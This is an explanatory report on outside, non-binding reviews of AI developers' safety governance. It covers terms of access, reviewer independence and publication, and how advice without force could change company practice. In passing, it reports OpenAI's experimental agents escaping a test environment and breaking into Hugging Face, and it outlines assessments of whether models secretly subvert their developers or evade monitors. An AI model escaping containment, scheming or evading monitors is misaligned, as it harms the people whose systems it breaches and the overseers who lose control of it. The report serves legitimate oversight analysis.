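# External non-binding reviews of AI developers' governance and whether they change practice

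## What an invited, non-binding governance review is

A governance review of an AI developer is an outside examination of how the company makes, documents and checks its decisions about safety. It covers the company rather than any one model, including who may approve a release, what evidence they see first, and whether anyone checks that they followed the company's own rules. A review is *invited* when the developer requests or consents to it, on terms the developer has agreed to. It is *non-binding* when the developer may reject the findings without legal or contractual penalty.

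The case for such reviews starts from how little outsiders can see. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an information gap between the people who carry out a company's safety rules and nearly everyone else, including customers, governments, rival developers, the board and many of the company's own staff. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that no law requires outside evaluation. The EU's AI Act only recommends it.

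### How a developer makes safety decisions

Most large developers now have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company watches for and what it will do about them. Homewood and colleagues put the number of companies with one at twelve in May 2025. The frameworks typically pair a capability threshold with a response. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's planned response includes automated filters on the model's use, access controls and security measures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

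These frameworks began as voluntary promises, and parts of them now overlap with legal duties. OpenAI wrote a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Even this framework says only that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts.

A framework sets rules in advance, but someone still has to argue that the current models are safe enough under them. Anthropic does this in a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report sets out how the models could cause catastrophe, the evidence on what they can do, the safeguards in place, how much risk remains, and whether the company thinks the benefits justify it. Staff experts write the draft and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge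 of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, only after making those decisions, unless the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. In that case, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

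Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms, reviews the evidence before each covered release and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and call for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Some of this may soon be out of date, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a stricter sequence in which a model must now pass one safety review to move from research to staff use and another before public release. The advisory group and the board committee both keep a role.

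At either company, internal specialists mostly make recommendations and executives decide. An outside reviewer with non-binding findings is therefore in much the same position as OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group, except that the reviewer is not appointed by a manager and may be able to publish.

### Four kinds of outside work

News coverage tends to call all outside scrutiny "evaluation" or "auditing", which hides large differences in what the outsiders look at.

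The most familiar kind of external review is model testing, in which outsiders give a model tasks and record what it does. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged external tests of several abilities, including working alone for long periods, deceiving, planning laboratory work and hacking. Such results describe the model but don't show whether the company took any notice of them.

A methodology review examines how the developer tested a model, or how it reasoned from the tests to a conclusion about risk, without testing the model itself. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, does both methodology reviews and model testing. In its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the danger of models automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026),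 the reviewers' material included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Most published invited reviews that go beyond model testing are methodology reviews.

A compliance review checks whether a developer followed its own framework. Anthropic has committed to commissioning one about once a year, limited to procedure. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an *adequacy* review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough, because a company can comply fully with a weak one. They also prefer the word "review" to "audit" because audits usually concern legal obligations, follow more formal methods and give a higher level of assurance. Vague commitments make compliance hard to check. For example, Homewood and colleagues quote a clause in which Anthropic said it "may" seek outside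 expert input, and a reviewer could never find a breach of that clause because it requires nothing.

Anthropic's self-examination of October 2024 illustrates the difference between compliance and methodology. In the change log of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after its framework's deadline, which is a small compliance failure. It also admits that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A company could make that second mistake while meeting every deadline, and it seems more worrying because a badly run test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

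A governance review examines a company's whole system for making decisions. Suppose OpenAI's leadership released a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. A compliance reviewer would have to find the decision compliant, since the 2025 framework allows it. A governance reviewer would ask whether the framework *should* allow it, whether the group had enough time and information, and whether the board heard about the disagreement. Few invited reviews are this broad. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a partial example. METR assessed whole companies, with their consent, and used private information about how they use and monitor AI internally, but it focused more on how much risk existed inside those companies than on how they make decisions.

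The term "embedded assessor", which became common in autumn 2026, means an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for a period with agreed access. Such a person could do any of the four jobs, so the term does not name a fifth kind. When OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors in November 2026, it told NPR that no standards for such work yet existed, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their assignments, which are mostly model testing and methodology review, with some checking of safeguards. None of the four is assigned to examine how OpenAI's leaders make decisions.

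### Who the reviewers are

METR is the most prominent of them. NPR reports that it takes no payment from AI companies, though METR acknowledges that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because it needs access to their unreleased models. Apollo Research specialises in whether models deceive or sabotage, and its *Scheming research* includes assessments of OpenAI models before release. Transluce, a research nonprofit, has the task of finding what OpenAI's own alignment tests miss. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. SecureBio, another nonprofit, evaluates what models can do in biology. The consulting firm Accenture has an embedded role at Anthropic and a separate commercial relationship with the company, promoting its tools to businesses.

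Homewood and colleagues compared the types of organisation that could conduct compliance reviews and found no obvious candidate. They rate evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research high on knowledge of AI but low on compliance experience. They rate the Big Four accounting firms the opposite way, so they suggest that a company might hire one of each.

### What "invited" and "non-binding" rule out

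Three other kinds of scrutiny can look similar to an invited, non-binding review, but they differ in who starts the process and what happens if the company refuses.

A regulator inspects a company under a legal power. The inspector chooses the questions, and the company faces penalties if it refuses to answer them or to fix problems. AI developers have little experience of routine inspection, but California recently used compulsory powers against OpenAI. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company in November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state is seeking injunctions, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each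 proven violation. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

A court-ordered monitor starts work after a judge orders a company to change or the company settles a case. The monitor, often a lawyer, checks whether the company makes the changes and reports to the court. A company that defies the order can be punished for contempt. The California suit could in principle lead to a monitor, since the attorney general is asking a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

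An uninvited rating has no more force than an invited review, and it lacks the company's consent and usually the access that comes with consent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades developers whether or not they agree to it. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it told OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which a governance review might also recommend. The raters have some contact with the companies through a questionnaire. In the answers that Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and others as its outside testers. But a company can leave a questionnaire blank, and the raters are not on site to ask staff why.

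A company can bind itself to *hold* a review and stay free to ignore the findings. Anthropic's yearly compliance check works like this, and so do the reviews of risk reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request since April 2026. A non-binding review can still have consequences. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review showing that a company knew of a danger and did nothing could later help to prove negligence in court. That may push a company to act on advice or, equally, to avoid asking for any.

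### Four levels of change

"The company changed its practice after the review" can mean almost anything, from correcting a sentence to cancelling a product. A four-level scale distinguishes these changes. In an invented example, reviewers of a developer called Larkfield find that its monitoring system covers only half of what its AI agents do inside the company.

1. **A document.** Larkfield corrects its risk report, which had implied that the monitoring covered everything.
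2. **A procedure.** Larkfield makes a rule that no team may start a new agent until somebody has connected it to the monitoring system.
3. **A structure or budget.** Larkfield hires six people to run the monitoring and has them report to a board committee instead of the head of product.
4. **A decision to release, delay or stop.** Larkfield holds back its next model for two months, until the monitoring covers all the agents.

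The burden on the company generally rises with each level. Correcting a report takes a few days' work, while a two-month delay can lose customers to a rival. But the scale does not measure how much safer anyone is. A new procedure that staff follow every day may do more good than a single delay, and a corrected risk report might persuade a board to order the delay. Reviewers also do not always ask for the fourth level. Homewood and colleagues set out options for a company that fails a compliance review. The least demanding delays nothing, and even the "comprehensive" approach delays only certain actions until the company complies in key areas.

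### The problem of attribution

Suppose that in March a Larkfield engineer notices that the system deletes its monitoring logs after seven days, too soon for anyone to investigate an incident. Managers schedule a fix for June. In April the outside reviewers notice the same problem and recommend keeping the logs for a year. Larkfield makes the change in June and announces that it has adopted the recommendation.

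Everything in the announcement is true, but the review may have changed nothing. Attributing a change to a review means showing that it would not have happened without the review. The adoption rate, the share of a review's recommendations that the company carried out, cannot show this, because the log fix counts as a success whatever its cause. Internal and external findings may also overlap because outside reviewers have seen the company's own findings. METR's reviewers had a draft of an internal review when they examined Anthropic's risk report, and reviewers with such material can end up recommending fixes for faults that the company's staff had already found.

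A review can still deserve credit when somebody inside the company already knew about the problem. Perhaps the engineer had told only a colleague. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management, and in that case the review brings the problem to management's attention. Larkfield's managers might also have dropped the June fix to save money if an outsider had not been about to write about it. The same paper cites research on auditing that found employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, so a company may fix a fault before the reviewers arrive, leaving no recommendation to count.

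The causes of a change are even harder to separate after a public crisis. OpenAI tightened its safeguards in the months after the Hugging Face break-in, a period that also brought independent reports, a subpoena and heavy press coverage. The company said in August that its new measures were part of a wider tightening as its models grew more capable, not solely a response to the incident. An outsider would want dated records showing that the company had not planned a change before the review, or a comparison with a similar developer that had no review, before crediting the review with that change. Companies rarely publish such records, and there are few developers to compare.

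## How reviews are designed: questions, access and the right to publish

Much of what a review can achieve depends on its terms of reference, the written agreement between developer and reviewer on the questions, the period, access, confidentiality and publication. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe these agreements as one-off contracts whose terms seldom become public. They point out that developers have a lot of influence over when a review happens, what it covers and what comes out of it.

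The earliest terms gave reviewers few rights and little influence. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains why METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit. A nondisclosure agreement covered all of the work, so METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. In autumn 2026, with the Hugging Face break-in still in the news, Anthropic and OpenAI published enough of their terms for outsiders to compare them.

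### Two proposals

Homewood and colleagues, who deal only with compliance reviews, group their design options into three packages. In the "minimalist" package, a Big Four accounting firm compares organisation charts and published documents with the safety framework as written. The company announces that a review took place, delays nothing whatever the result, and decides when to hold another. It could then truthfully say that it had undergone an outside compliance review, even though the public would have learned almost nothing from it.

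The middle package adds an evaluation firm, internal documents and staff interviews, and the company publishes the overall result. The "comprehensive" package pairs the accountants with domain experts and gives them access to technical systems too. Both packages repeat the review every year. Under the comprehensive package, the public still gets only a summary, and key stakeholders receive the detailed results privately.

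It matters which sources of information a reviewer can use, because each can contradict the one before. Suppose the organisation chart at Larkfield, the invented developer, shows a safety committee. A reviewer with only the chart would see no problem. But internal reports might show that the committee last met in March, and interviews might reveal that engineers don't wait for its approval. Checking the release software would settle whether a model can ship without that approval.

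Homewood and colleagues also ask how a reviewer should judge compliance when the framework is vague. One option is to translate it into a *control framework*, a list of specific measures the reviewer can check individually. A promise to "monitor internal agents" might become two controls, one requiring that every agent's actions be logged and the other that a named team read the alerts within a day. Another option is a *process framework*, in which the reviewer rates how mature each process is against a target. Translating the framework requires judgment, and a company that does it itself could make the test easier.

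Brundage and colleagues want broader audits, closer to governance reviews, that cover a company's safety decisions, information security and internal use of AI as well as its products. They sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company more fully. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company, so a clean result at any lower level leaves that possibility open.

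They also think each audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions no longer apply, because a change to a model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Outdated findings seem less of a problem for governance reviews than for model tests, since a company's approval process usually changes more slowly than its models.

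### Who picks the reviewer, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose who reviews them. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story published by The Indian Express, reports that experts see this as a threat to independence. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

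Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets fairly detailed limits on who may review its risk reports. Reviewers must understand how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. Their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individuals on the review and anyone above them may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people may be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone who works there. Executives still draw up the list of candidates, but they must consult the board, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice, so executives cannot appoint a friendly reviewer on their own authority.

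OpenAI has published no comparable selection rules for its embedded assessors. In many cases it approves individual members of the research teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement for the whole industry, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms.

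Funding raises the same worry. METR takes no payment from AI companies and relies on donors. METR's *Updates* (2026) records commitments of about $71 million over six months. Several developers have also given METR in-kind help through access to their models and tokens, the units in which companies meter a model's use. Anthropic, by contrast, will pay Accenture directly for its embedded work and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Goodfire may have had another kind of tie to OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

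Donations keep a reviewer independent of the companies, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic money unpredictable and too small to support evaluation on a large scale. It suggests that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, providing the first installment. A reviewer paid from such a fund would have less reason to please the company under review, but would still depend on the industry as a whole.

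### Which questions the reviewer may ask

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, sets the questions for one kind of methodology review. An outside reviewer of a risk report must cover whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees with it and what would reduce the risks further. The reviewer also judges the redactions, including whether any redacted material matters to the points of disagreement. METR applied similar criteria to the redactions in an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 (*Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review*, 2026).

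Such a review is compulsory only if two conditions hold together:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.
- The report is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each find that the second condition holds. The first depends on the company's own conclusion about its models, so for a time the duty had no practical effect. That appears to have changed in November 2026, when Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR had interpreted the evidence the same way, in remarks quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's next heavily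 redacted report on such a model should therefore have to go to an outside reviewer.

The trust can ask for a review of a whole risk report or any section of it without waiting for either condition, and Anthropic has committed to carrying one out. There is no public record of the trust asking for one. No request appears in Anthropic's log of policy changes, last updated in May 2026. METR published reviews of two sections of the August 2026 risk report, but did not state in its list of publications who prompted them. The lack of a record is weak evidence that the trust has never asked, because the log ends a month after the trust gained this power and, under the policy, a review at the trust's request can stay private.

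There is just as little on record about *compliance* reviews. Anthropic had promised them by the time Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025. The log includes the 2024 self-examination but no third-party review up to May 2026. Anthropic may have commissioned one without publishing it, since it promised only to commission them. But outsiders cannot tell whether a review was kept private or never happened, so the promise gives them little assurance that the company is following its rules.

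Anthropic's timetable also limits what a reviewer of a risk report can influence. The reviewer receives the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, usually after the chief executive has approved it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have the whole review done before the board's and may require this later. The comments can take longer than 30 days. METR's reviews of the two August sections appeared on October 20 and November 5, at least seven weeks after the report. Comments that late can improve the next report or prompt a change in safeguards, but they can't inform the original decision.

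OpenAI has taken a different approach, with a separate scope for each assessor. OpenAI has described its earlier outside testing as open-ended work in which teams apply their own methods to a capability. The November 2026 assessments start from a narrower brief. Apollo Research, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, will examine four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

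1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Strong tests designed to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

A specific claim gives the reviewer something definite to refute. But a review limited to such claims leaves out whatever they do not mention, such as what managers do when a monitor raises an alarm.

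METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR proposed a broader survey. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work look more like consulting than review. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

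Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks and covers the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also receive information on how test results affect decisions to release models. This is the nearest thing to a governance question, and the first engagement does not cover it.

### What the reviewer can see

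Developers have a legitimate security reason to limit access. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

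A company can reduce this danger without keeping reviewers out. It can log every file they open, give each reviewer access only to what they need, or have them read the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. Some safeguards can weaken the review, however. According to Reuters, companies and evaluators had discussed having employees watch the embedded teams as they worked. An engineer with something awkward to report might say less in front of a manager.

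Anthropic's October 2026 terms for METR are the most generous that either company has announced. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details where they really matter, after internal approval. Anthropic is concerned that evaluators may also work for other companies. METR does not share the embedded team's work even with colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

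Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that the law prevents a bank from removing its examiners, while no law would stop Anthropic from ending METR's access.

OpenAI's assessors get some of the resources that its researchers use, including source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and monitoring records, depending on the assessment. This technical access may be deep within the scope of each assessment, but access to people is much tighter. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves a list of employees to whom Apollo may speak. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports.

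The table compares the main terms. The OpenAI column combines the terms of several assessors, because the company agreed a different scope with each. The entry on delay comes from OpenAI's own announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff contact** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks | Apollo and Transluce speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved; assessors can ask to meet others |
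| **Internal messages** | Internal tools roughly match those of Anthropic's risk teams; the reported terms have no separate rule for messages | No access to internal Slack, according to the critic Sydney Von Arx |
| **Redaction** | Only in narrow categories agreed in advance; METR can object in public without revealing the content | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo's terms rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
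| **Delay** | No power to delay reported | OpenAI can request a delay |
| **Veto** | None over METR's findings | No general veto reported, but limits on what Apollo can publish from staff conversations and what Transluce can publish about internal-only models |

### Who controls what comes out

The companies did not start from these terms. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. One of them said Anthropic's position had apparently softened by October 8. A week later, Anthropic announced the METR terms. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its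 discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

METR's freedom is also the exception at Anthropic. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. But under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of risk reports will face no restriction on what they publish beyond protecting confidential information, so a review on SecureBio's terms would not seem to meet that standard. Anthropic says it needs the approval right with new evaluators while they learn how its models operate, and that it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review.

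A company that cannot veto a review can still redact much of it. METR disclosed in its November 2026 assessment of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research that redactions had hidden some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the material could help other developers move faster. Readers could see METR's conclusion but could not check much of the reasoning. They at least knew that something important was missing, which METR could not have told them under the nondisclosure agreements for its early work.

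Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. For example, an engineer at a hypothetical company, Larkfield, might tell an assessor that her team switches off a monitor at weekends. If the logs show the gaps, the assessor can publish. If the logs are missing, the assessor has to ask Larkfield to confirm her account. If Larkfield declines, the assessor can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but cannot publish what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. It probably most limits the publication of evidence about how people make decisions, because much of that evidence exists only in what they say to each other.

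Better technology can ease the conflict over secrets, but it doesn't settle who may publish the results. In August 2026, AVERI, Brundage's organisation, tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google could not see, while AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Both sides approved the code, and a hardware check helped enforce the arrangement when the encrypted prompts and weights entered a secure computing area at Google. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade its run. It then gave Google a confidential report, and neither side published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This was a model test, but a governance review could also give the reviewer excellent access and still tell the public very little.

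The *Frontier Risk Report* combined private and public reporting. METR gave the participating companies private reports with recommendations, and it needed each company's approval to publish that company's non-public information. METR says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI allowed it more editorial independence than in earlier engagements. Private advice can be blunter, since the company has less reason to fight over the wording, but outsiders cannot see the recommendations and so cannot check whether a company followed them. If a company can leave such an exercise without a public announcement, the public list of participants will also make the industry look more willing to take part than it is.

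### The case against OpenAI's terms

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics of the November programme mostly argue that it falls short of that promise. Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She objected that access without Slack and with a list of permitted colleagues is not like an employee's. She thinks interviews matter because staff can tell reviewers what the reviewers have missed. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said Altman had overpromised and the company now wanted "to quietly walk back" his promise.

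Mother Jones goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. Some of these critics have grievances against OpenAI, as Korbak had just lost his job there and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing it. But the published terms confirm the main factual complaints about access to staff.

In response, OpenAI points to the lack of standards and says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for checking its safety claims.

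That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it does little to support the claim that Altman has kept his promise. Assessors might well learn more about a training run from its records than from a month of Slack messages. But a governance reviewer who wants to know whether managers overruled a safety team needs the messages, and needs the team to feel free to talk.

Some standards did exist, but OpenAI lacked one that the companies had agreed to. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, had a standard, AEF-1, on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that METR staff contributed to it. In September 2026, evaluators set out minimum conditions in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators asked for control over their own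 findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, and argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company. In October, METR added its own proposal, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic meets those conditions fairly well. METR controls its findings apart from the redactions, has broad access, and takes no fees. Accenture does poorly on commercial independence because it also promotes Anthropic's products, and SecureBio doesn't control publication. At OpenAI, the assessors can draw their own conclusions and Apollo can describe what it was unable to assess, which partly meets the demand for transparency. However, the approved lists don't give assessors broad access, and they make private interviews difficult.

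Protection from retaliation is harder to judge at either company. A developer that disliked a report could simply not invite the reviewer back, without punishing anyone. METR and its partner Redwood Research acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders influenced how they drafted and redacted the Hugging Face report.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives companies a reason to hold some kind of outside review, but sets no minimum for what the reviewer must be able to ask, see or publish. The one-page pledge of September 2026 lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures, without explaining how companies should carry it out. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding". OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, but a much weaker programme might qualify too.

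### Whether the company must answer

A developer can be free to reject advice and still have to give the reviewer an explanation. Governments and companies in other fields sometimes accept such a rule, often called "comply or explain". For AI developers, the rule would let outsiders see which recommendations a company had considered and judge whether its reasons for refusing any of them were convincing.

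Neither company's published terms appear to include such a duty. Anthropic's policy requires an outside reviewer to recommend ways to reduce risk, and requires the next risk report to discuss changes in safeguards and missed goals, but it does not require Anthropic to answer each recommendation. Homewood and colleagues include a detailed report with follow-up actions among their options for disclosure, but even their comprehensive package makes only a summary public. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors give full reports to boards and executives, which would at least make it harder for a chief executive to keep bad news from the board.

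A company can respond to a review's recommendations even when it isn't required to. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, along with details of OpenAI's follow-up. Because both the recommendations and the follow-up are public, outsiders can trace what happened to the advice.

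## Theory: how advice without force could change a company

A company that can ignore its reviewers will follow their advice only if its managers come to think that is better than refusing. Little of the theory about why managers might do so deals directly with governance reviews. Most of it comes from interviews with ethics staff at technology companies, economic models of credit ratings, and models of technology races.

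### Four ways a review could work

In the simplest case, reviewers find something the managers didn't know. Homewood and colleagues expect outside compliance reviews to help partly because an independent reviewer can notice failures the company has overlooked. If Larkfield's managers already wanted their monitoring to cover every AI agent, learning that it missed some would be enough to make them fix the gap.

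Often, though, someone inside the company already knows about a problem and can't get it fixed. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who worked on the fairness and accountability of AI at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. Most commonly, their organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Some staff used this in meetings by asking questions like "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the investigative news organisation. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), another qualitative study, describes ethics workers who have little formal power and so have to rely on personal influence, often at some risk to themselves.

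A review could give such people a credible outsider's written finding instead of a hypothetical question. But neither study tested this, and safety teams at today's largest developers may have more formal power than the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in 2019.

A review can also discourage a company from refusing its advice by letting customers, investors, regulators or the public see the refusal. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a similar effect with news coverage. Each user who adopts a product brings its developer a benefit *b*, and making the product safe costs the developer *c*. A careful news source judges the developer correctly with probability *q*. If every user follows that source, a safe developer earns *qb* − *c* on average and an unsafe one earns (1 − *q*)*b*. The safe developer therefore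 earns more only if (2*q* − 1)*b* is greater than *c*.

If *b* is 10 and coverage is right 90% of the time, it is worth it for a company to spend up to 8 on safety. The limit falls to 2 when coverage is right 60% of the time, and to zero at 50%, when coverage tells users no more than chance would. By the same logic, a vague public summary of a review puts little pressure on a company, even if many people read it.

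Finally, a review could influence a company through its rivals. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), a company that cuts its spending on safety to move faster gives its competitors a reason to do the same. A review might help reverse this by showing each company that the others have accepted the same burden. Homewood and colleagues point out that some developers, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have released, so evidence about one company's safeguards could affect another's decisions.

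Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government making them. In their model, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm's technology exceeds what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, both firms race. In a middle range, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and if the danger is high enough, only restraint can. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Reviewers who reported on unreleased models could shorten that delay, but only if the rival saw their findings.

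### The reputational account

A company might also invite a review because doing so makes it look responsible. It can then choose a mild reviewer, set a narrow question, adopt the easy recommendations and carry on much as before. The nearest well-studied case is the credit rating agency, which judges how likely a bond is to default and usually collects its fee from the company selling the bond.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models why a rating agency paid by the seller of an investment may inflate its ratings. The agency examines the investment, gets an imperfect signal of its quality and shows the seller a proposed rating. The seller pays only if it wants the rating published. The agency therefore risks losing its fee if it proposes a bad rating, but it risks its reputation if it gives an undeserved good rating and the investment later defaults. Inflating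 ratings is most profitable when many investors take them at face value and defaults are rare, as in a boom. A second agency can make matters worse, because the seller can approach both and buy only the better rating.

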